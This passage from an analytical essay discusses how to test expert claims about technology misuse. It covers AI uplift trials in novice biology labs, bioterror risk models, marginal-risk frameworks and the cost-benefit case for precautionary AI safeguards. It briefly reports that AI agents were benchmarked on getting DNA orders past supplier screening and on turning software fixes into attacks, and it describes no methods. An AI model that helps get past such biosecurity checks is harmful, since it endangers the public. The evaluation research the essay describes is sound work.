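| Countries able to build a bomb can be persuaded not to | Beaton and John Maddox, 1962 | The right incentives | Mostly held: nine nuclear states | 64 | None; a choice |
| No bioterror or bioerror will cause a million casualties by 2020 | Pinker, 2017 | No precedent, few willing | Won under the agreed rule; cause of Covid-19 disputed | 3, to the deadline | Skill, few willing people |

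In 1962 Beaton and Maddox gave India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as examples of countries that could build a nuclear bomb but had chosen not to. India and Israel later built one. By 1966 Beaton had become one of the most pessimistic forecasters of nuclear proliferation.

### What the table can prove

Seven of the eleven claims failed or weakened, but this doesn't mean such claims fail 64% of the time. Most of these cases are in the table because they are famous, so it has the same bias as Clarke's examples.

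A simple calculation shows how strong this selection bias can be. Let e be the share of all dismissals that turn out wrong, a the chance that people remember a wrong one, and b the chance that they remember a correct one. Then

share of remembered dismissals that were wrong = ea / [ea + (1 − e)b].

If only 5% of dismissals are wrong, and people remember half of the wrong ones but 1% of the correct ones, about 72% of the dismissals they remember will be wrong. A list in which 64% of the dismissals were wrong could therefore come from experts who are nearly always right. It could also come from experts who are usually wrong, since nobody has measured how often people remember each kind of dismissal.

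Predictions registered in advance give a different impression. The Long Now Foundation reviewed nine predictions about 2020 that nobody had bet against, including over-the-counter tickets to the Moon and the teleportation of textbooks. It judged that two had come true, one partly had and six had not, so a sceptic who dismissed all nine would have been right about most of them. These nine are not a fair sample either, because the foundation picked them from a longer list and few concerned misuse.

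The table also mixes very different actors. Groves was wrong about a superpower with spies and forced labour, and his error is no reason to expect a small group to build a bomb. The Nth Country Experiment and the two virus projects concerned trained scientists. Only four rows are mainly about terrorists, hobbyists or other small groups. The claims about drones and printed guns failed or weakened, while no attack has refuted Mueller's claim or that of Jefferson and colleagues. The need for guarded materials or scarce laboratory skill supported the latter two claims but not the first two. This is consistent with diffusion, but four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule.

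A weapon design on paper or a virus made in a secure laboratory disproves the claim that "nobody can do this", but it doesn't show that anybody will be harmed. Nearly sixty years after three physicists designed a nuclear bomb from public sources, no terrorist has exploded one.

Readers can use the table to refute sweeping statements, but not to estimate how likely the next claim is to fail. One failed claim is enough to show that a confident, well-informed expert can be wrong, and one that has held for decades shows that dangerous abilities do not always spread quickly.

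### How to draw a fair sample

To estimate that probability, researchers would have to collect claims without knowing how they turned out. They could take the transcripts of all US congressional hearings on the misuse of technology from 1980 to 2015, mark each statement that some kind of actor could not do some harmful thing, and draw 200 at random. For each claim, they would record the speaker, the actor, the barrier and any deadline. People who had not chosen the claims would then look up what happened and score demonstrations, small attacks and mass-casualty attacks separately.

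Many of the claims would be too vague to score. The researchers should report how many, because leaving them out without saying so would make the record look clearer than it is. Even the bet between Rees and Pinker, which specified a number, a deadline and a stake, needed a new rule.

Older claims have also had more time to fail, so one from 1980 that still holds has passed a much harder test than one from 2014. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the number of failures by the total years for which they followed the claims. If they followed 200 claims for an average of ten years each and 30 failed, the rate would be 1.5% a year. At a steady rate, about 86% of such claims would last ten years. The rate is unlikely to be steady, since a barrier such as cost may weaken for years before it fails. It would therefore be better to calculate the rate separately for each kind of barrier and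 actor.

Hearings have their own bias, because politicians hold them on subjects that already worry people. Intelligence estimates would make a good second source. Analysts write them regularly, date them and often estimate how many years a development will take. Yusuf's survey shows that historians can check these estimates against events decades later. But Yusuf could use only declassified documents, and an agency may be slower to release embarrassing ones.

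The researchers should draw a sample of warnings in the same way. Yusuf found that forecasts of nuclear proliferation were generally far too pessimistic, and that independent experts exaggerated more than intelligence agencies did. If 15% of dismissals and 90% of warnings failed within ten years, a dismissal would still be the better guide.

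## Testing beginners with and without AI help

Researchers can test some new claims by giving beginners a task and counting how many complete it. For safety, they use harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous virus, or they ask for a written plan that experts then grade.

Most recent trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a tool, such as an AI model, than without it. Researchers typically assign people at random to work either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone, then compare the two groups.

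### The picture in 2024

In an early exercise in 2023, a few small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible", but the exercise had no comparison group. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that nobody had checked how much the students could have learned from an ordinary internet search.

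Two larger studies compared people working with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. RAND had 45 people plan attacks in groups. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but chance could explain differences of that size.

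Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. They considered marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing tools already make possible, and search engines already gave people much of the same information. They also pointed out that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models, but their conclusion was a fair reading of the studies that existed. But those studies were few and small, and all of them tested planning. Nobody had yet run a large test of whether AI helped beginners at a laboratory bench.

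### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners with and without AI help in the summer of 2025, as reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

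The organisers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the machines. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that succeeded.

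| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

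There were signs that AI helped modestly. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore more likely helped than not, but the data do not rule out that it slightly hindered people.

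AI made no clear difference to who finished. Nine of the 153 near-beginners finished, five of them without AI, so the claim that no beginner can do this is wrong, although most cannot. This suggests a true success rate between 3% and 11% for similar people in similar conditions.

The results also give a real example of the correlated steps that complicate event trees. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about four people would have done both, but nine did. The people who dropped out, and so failed at both, explain only a little of the difference. Some beginners were evidently much better at this work than others.

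The nine passed each task separately, in a laboratory someone else had equipped, and none of them made a virus from scratch. The virus they produced is also simpler to build than influenza. The first section's claim that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds would hold for people like these only if the obstacles left out of the trial stopped more than 98% of those who got this far. Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together and working with a harder virus might well stop that many, but nobody has measured it.

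### What the experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasters' median predictions for the core sequence with the results.

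| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, overestimating how well beginners would do. Research on experts and beginners gives reason to expect this error, although with only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The virologists were more accurate than the others about the proportional gain from AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is close to the pooled estimate, while the medians for all 77 imply that AI would more than double it.

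People had reason to expect more from AI. On the laboratory troubleshooting test mentioned earlier, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That result surprised forecasters, because most experts in an earlier survey by the same institute, published in 2025, thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on such a test until after 2030. Experts then overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

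The forecasters changed their views of the risk only slightly after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, had been 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

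### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

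Participants' conversations with the models suggest that much of the trouble came from wrong answers, even though the result seems to support the argument that laboratory skill is mostly tacit. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the DNA task by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. A model could in principle make both choices from the sequences alone.

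In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right pieces, yet only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

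That percentage may overstate the average beginner's manual skill, because people who avoided the models' mistakes were probably more capable in other ways too. Even so, 31 people could not have succeeded on their final attempt, however good their manual skills were. Wrong advice is also a barrier that better models can lower. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models cope better with badly written questions and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

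Newer models still have not solved the whole problem. *BenchBench-Cloning*, a set of tests published in October 2026, measures whether models can plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required developing a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each task, it failed 14 of the 50 every time, usually through errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. It solved the other 36 at least once, which could be very useful to someone able to tell the good plan from the bad ones, but a beginner might have to try them to find out.

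### Larger gains on a computer

Uplift is much larger on tasks without bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI can't explain the difference between the two results.

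Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy attempted the written problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Virologists scored 22% when they could use the internet for 15 to 30 minutes per question but could not use AI. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests the novices sometimes rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

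AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets. Everyone working on that set had received the research paper describing the method, so they had little left to search for. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If having the paper explains the result, much of what AI offers beginners is help with finding and summarising the right source, which is less useful for manual work.

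By June 2026, AI models could do some of the work of trained biologists with no beginner involved. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting orders past the checks that DNA suppliers use. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. OpenAI's November system card, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its newest model can carry out alone.

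It is still unclear how well such scores predict real laboratory ability. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a grant to Turner and colleagues to study this question.

### Newer trials of planning

Several companies still test people's planning, partly because this is quicker and safer than testing laboratory work. In a trial at Amazon, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with help from a model the company had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports material uplift for radiological plans but none for biological ones. Amazon then changed the model, which no longer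 crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

The finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out a smaller or less consistent benefit. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise a plan they had written without it.

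The graders also estimated each plan's chance of success. The more sceptical of the two expert panels gave biological plans written with AI an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Nobody can check that estimate, and the virologists' forecasts are a reason to suspect that experts overrate what beginners could do with a plan.

The company Reflection ran a much smaller planning trial before releasing its model Beam. To find out what Beam would add, it compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier had a large effect, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two AI models can't establish that, because both might help novices equally. Reflection is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more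 capable models.

Anthropic has tested people who already have training. In a 2026 trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable, and this trial did not involve a laboratory either. Chan and colleagues expect trained people to gain more from AI than beginners do. If so, a trial of beginners may understate how much AI helps trained people.

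### What a null result can show

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference. How much it proves depends on the trial's power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had much less power than intended. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%. AI may therefore still have nearly doubled the rate, but the null result is strong evidence against the larger effects that people had expected. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been almost impossible.

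Small trials can also make AI look more useful than it is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are too high for people working alone. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI fails. In an early version of the setup, a model that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

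Uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without AI, so it is zero if everybody in both groups fails, but also if everybody succeeds. Even a precise null result therefore would not show that a task is infeasible. The evidence about feasibility is in the success rates themselves. In the laboratory trial, the five people who finished with only the internet are more relevant to the claim that beginners can't do the task than the comparison between the groups.

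A null result also goes out of date quickly. Companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. By December 2026, anyone could download models much better than the ones the participants had used, at least on general tests. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposed running a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores are still a good guide. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, rightly calls such studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". The organiser who wrote for METR thought the shortage of people who can run them was a bigger obstacle than the money.

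The conditions of a trial can bias the result in either direction. Participants had eight weeks, and some who had completed most of the steps might have finished with more time. They also could not study at home, take a course or ask questions on a forum, as a determined person could. But they had a safe laboratory, free materials, quick test results for their DNA and no reason to hide what they were doing. Nobody knows whether the restrictions or the advantages matter more, so the success rate for beginners elsewhere could be higher or lower than 6%.

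### How to read such a trial

- **Who took part?** "Novice" covers very different people. Half of those in the laboratory trial came from the biological sciences, and Amazon required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for every kind of plan except nuclear.
- **What did the comparison group have?** To measure what AI adds, it should have everything except AI. If it used another AI model, the trial measures only the difference between the two.
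- **Did anyone do the work?** A good grade for a written plan is an expert's prediction that the plan would succeed.
- **How many people succeeded without AI?** If almost nobody or almost everybody did, the trial will reveal little about uplift.
- **How large an effect could the trial have missed?** The interval around the estimate answers this better than the words "not significant".
- **Was the main measure fixed in advance?** Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core sequence as theirs. They calculated the 1.4-fold estimate afterwards, so it deserves somewhat less weight.
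- **Which models did people use, and could they use them fully?** Look for the date, whether the safety filters were on, and how much practice people had with AI.
- **What did the organisers provide?** Every item on that list is a barrier the trial did not test.
- **Who paid?** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers registered their plans in advance and hid the groups from the assessors, which left a funder little room to influence the result.

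## From "possible" to "likely", and deciding before the evidence is in

Nine beginners completed the core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial, so the claim that no beginner can do such work is false. It doesn't follow that anybody will use the skill to attack people. An attacker would have to want mass casualties, prefer this method to easier ones, and complete the whole undertaking before the police notice.

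### The step from "easier" to "likely"

Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, examined an argument that bioethicists have applied to one new technology after another since the 1970s. In outline, it runs:

1. Some people want to cause mass destruction.
2. Bioterrorism is one way to do it.
3. The new technology makes it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen.
4. It makes it cheaper.
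5. It makes it easier to hide the work from the authorities.
6. Terrorists are therefore likely to use the technology.
7. A major attack would be very bad, so bioethicists ought to take the risk very seriously.

Holm accepts the first two statements and agrees that a major attack would be terrible, but he doubts the claims about ease, cost and hiding. Writers on the subject tend to imagine a "biohacker" who designs, grows and spreads a new organism from a suburban garage without falling ill or making the neighbours suspicious. Holm considers such powers partly mythical. The laboratory trial tested only some of these steps, so it can't show whether he is right about the whole process.

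He also questions the inference to "likely". If a technology raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the attack is ten times as likely but still very unlikely. Statements 3 to 5 support only "more likely than before". But someone who wants to save the argument can drop the word "likely" and still conclude that the risk deserves attention, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect because the loss would be so large. Supporters of the argument then have to estimate both the probability and the loss.

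Holm's remaining objections concern the size of the loss. Writers on catastrophic risk reserve "catastrophic" for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of that, but he expects governments to respond with regulation and surveillance strict enough that statements 3 to 5 would no longer be true. A catastrophic attack would therefore have to come before any smaller one had alarmed governments, which he thinks is possible but not very likely.

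This reasoning works best for weapons such as anthrax, where killing more people takes more material and more skill. A contagious virus spreads by itself, so the first successful release could also be the largest, and the crackdown would come too late for the first million victims. Holm agrees that governments should try to prevent such an attack, provided they weigh the benefit against the burden that surveillance and regulation place on citizens.

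He adds that even 100,000 deaths a year from bioterrorism would be far fewer than the 842,000 people who die each year from lack of clean water. That is a fair point about how bioethicists should spend their time, but it is less relevant to whether an AI company should add a safeguard, because omitting the safeguard would not improve access to clean water.

### Motive, substitutes and the risk of arrest

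There is little evidence on how many people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti (2025) collected it in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. One review of past cases found about two science or engineering graduates in 30 years who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could have made one. From this, Righetti estimates roughly one attempt per hundred million such graduates a year. Known plots against American presidents have been several times more common, at about eight per hundred million Americans a year.

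Most violent people have easier options, since a gun or a bomb can bring revenge or publicity sooner. An epidemic may also kill the attacker's own supporters, and both al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. But a loner has fewer supporters to protect, and a few extremist ideologies favour killing as many people as possible.

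The likelihood of misuse also depends on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put a month into such a project, about a third would last three months and only 8% a year. Yet forecasters expected most of the successes among graduates without laboratory training to come from people who kept going for at least six months. An AI model would therefore increase the danger most if it let people succeed before they lost interest.

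Detection is an uneven deterrent. In studies that Righetti reviewed, between a fifth and a quarter of lone attackers revealed details of their plans beforehand, which gives the police a chance to stop them. But lone terrorists in the United States were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die.

### What quiet years show when few people try

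No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. That could be because the work is too hard or because hardly anybody has tried. But some people probably don't try because they expect to fail, and some of them might change their minds if a tool made success more likely. So the low number of attempts is not a separate safeguard that would remain if the work became easier.

The number of attempts is uncertain. Public records list about eight cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year. If failed attempts with other agents are just as badly recorded, more people are willing to try than the records suggest, and a smaller share of attempts succeed. The lower success rate is reassuring about today's tools, but the larger number of people willing to try is worrying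 if tools improve.

As with nuclear terrorism, years without a deliberate epidemic do little to distinguish a small risk from a much larger one. If the risk were 0.15% a year, the chance of thirty years passing without one would be 96%. If the risk were seven times as high, the chance would still be 73%. The record is good evidence only against much higher risks, such as 10% a year, which would reduce the chance to 4%.

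### An estimate for lone attackers

Those two annual figures, 0.15% and about seven times that, come from Righetti's own model. It covers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, and epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough money to try, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also handle the practical side of an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The central estimates for the first four are:

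| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also handle the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives 0.8 attacks per hundred years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly risk is 0.16%. His full simulation, which draws each input from a range instead of using a single value, gives a median of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. About three-quarters of the risk comes from the PhD biologists, who make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model, so on these figures ordinary people pose little of today's danger.

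Righetti then considers a future AI model that lets an extra 10% of the graduates make a virus as complex as influenza within three months, and helps them write a workable plan. The laboratory trial found no gain of that size from the models of 2025. In this scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%. Median deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the figure an American government agency uses, the increase costs about $100 billion a year.

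Much of that increase depends on Righetti's assumption that people outside the PhD group would be twice as willing to try once they thought they could succeed. Without the doubling, the rounded inputs give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their medians were a little lower, at 0.1% a year without the AI model and 0.6% with it. This agreement gives only limited support to the estimates, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft estimates first, and some individual ranges did not overlap at all. The figures for deaths are medians, but weighing costs against benefits requires the mean. The baseline range runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the spread is roughly log-normal, the mean is about four times the median, because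 a few enormous epidemics account for much of the expected harm.

### Compared with what?

Righetti's increase is the difference between a world with a powerful AI adviser and a world without one. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has to ask what it would add to the tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides this question of marginal risk into six steps. One of its examples is the use of open-weight models to find security flaws in software.

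1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they needed only one flaw while defenders had to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
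4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model in this way.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against it.** Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

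They judged the marginal risk low. They reached a very different conclusion about their other example, sexual images altered to show someone who never consented. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find. A single verdict on whether open-weight models are dangerous would have hidden this difference.

The reassuring verdict no longer held by 2026, when an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. But because Kapoor and colleagues had listed their assumptions, later readers can see which ones to recheck. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies and found that six left the analysis incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

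Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps do not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

The choice of baseline can also make a growing danger look small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparing a new model with a world before modern AI from comparing it with the riskiest models already available. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, every company can truthfully report a small increase, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that safety standards could erode this way without anyone noticing, or collapse suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and the others follow.

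Percentages can also hide how large a risk is. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart disease means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Companies should therefore give the added risk as a number of expected deaths or dollars, together with the total risk and the baseline.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them without having determined that the model needed them, because its policy required them unless it could show that a model's abilities were far enough below a danger threshold.

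OpenAI made a similar choice in July, turning on its stronger safeguards for a new product even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought releasing the product without those safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible."

These decisions put the burden of proof on the developer. Societies place that burden differently depending on which mistake they fear more. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove guilt because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. Drug regulators make manufacturers show that a medicine is safe because patients can't easily check for themselves.

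Timing is part of the case for making AI developers carry the burden. Waiting for the result of a long laboratory trial would have exposed the public in the meantime. Anthropic's safeguards were also limited to extended help with weapons, rather than single facts that anyone could look up, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model was safe enough. Using them early gave its staff practice before the safeguards were certain to be needed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision for similar reasons in *Risky Business*.

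The obvious objection is that almost nothing can pass such a test. Even 3,000 failed attempts would only just support a claim that fewer than one in a thousand succeed, and nobody can rule out that a search engine, a textbook or a university course will someday help a murderer. The same argument also counts against blocking answers, since a blocked answer might have helped a scientist stop an outbreak. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might sometimes block legitimate questions.

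In practice, Anthropic's test did distinguish between models. The company had concluded that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stricter safeguards, and when it released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, it gave Sonnet 4 the ordinary ones. The objection has more force against OpenAI, which used almost the same words about missing evidence for its next major model, GPT-5. A company that justifies a precaution by uncertainty should say what result would end the precaution, because otherwise it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

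The laboratory trial's later null result doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because the companies had to decide before anyone knew it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It is more useful to ask how probable the harm must be to justify the burden of a particular precaution than to demand proof of danger or proof of safety, since neither demand resolves the dilemma.

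### How likely is likely enough?

Let p be the yearly probability of a harmful event and L the loss if it happens. Without a precaution, the expected loss is pL a year. A precaution that costs C a year and removes a share e of the expected loss leaves (1 − e)pL, so the total cost with it is C + (1 − e)pL. The precaution pays if this is less than pL, which means that

p > C / (eL).

If the precaution costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of the expected loss from a $10 billion event, the threshold probability is $10 million / (0.2 × $10 billion) = 0.5% a year.

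| Change to the example | Threshold per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The precaution costs $100 million | 5% |
| It removes 2% of the expected loss instead of 20% | 5% |
| The loss would be $100 billion | 0.05% |

This changes what each side has to prove. Supporters of the precaution have to show that the probability of an attack is above 0.5% a year, that the precaution would remove a fifth of the expected loss, and that the $10 million includes hidden costs such as delays to honest research. They don't have to show that an attack is likely. Opponents can win without showing that an attack is impossible, if they show that the probability is below 0.5%, that the precaution is easy to get around, or that its true cost is much higher. It isn't enough for supporters to say that an attack can't be ruled out, or for opponents to say that one has never happened, because thirty years without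 an attack is consistent with an annual risk of 0.5%.

When p is uncertain, the rule should use its average, which can be far from the most plausible value. If someone is 90% sure the risk is 0.01% a year but allows a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is about 1%. The precaution is then worth taking, even though that person thinks the risk is probably fifty times too small to justify it.

When the possible loss is very large, a precaution can be worth its cost even if the probability is very low, so the dispute over probability matters less. At $8.75 million per life, the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's typical epidemic would be a loss of about $22 trillion. A $10 million precaution that removed a fifth of that risk would be worth its cost at a yearly probability of about one in 440,000. A sceptic would do better to challenge how much risk the precaution is assumed to remove. For example,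 a safeguard on a closed AI model stops protecting people once an open-weight model offers the same help. If that happens after four months, the precaution removes only a third as much of the year's risk, and the threshold in the original example triples to 1.5%.

The rule fails if someone enters an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then justifies any expense. Holm argues that even an attack that killed a tenth of humanity would be a finite loss and so would not give governments a "blank cheque". The rule also doesn't account for how costs and losses are distributed. An AI company pays for its safeguards, while strangers would bear most of the loss from an attack, so a company that counted only its own money would adopt too few precautions.

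### A beginner and a small firm's network

The owner of a small firm might hear that only skilled hackers can break into a company's network, and wonder whether to believe it. The claim needs its five missing parts before anyone can check it:

> Someone with no training in computer security, working alone with free tools, rented criminal services and a downloadable AI model, will gain access to the private files of a particular firm with 20 employees in fewer than one in a hundred serious attempts made before the end of 2027.

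The word "particular" matters because a criminal who doesn't care which firm they break into can keep trying others. With a success rate of 0.5% per firm, someone who tried 200 similar firms would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

The main barrier is skill. Money is a minor obstacle, and no mathematical proof or physical limit protects the network as a whole, even if the firm's encryption is unbreakable. The firm's own defences matter, especially how quickly it installs security updates and whether a stolen password is enough to log in. The risk of arrest deters some people, but less so when the attacker is in another country.

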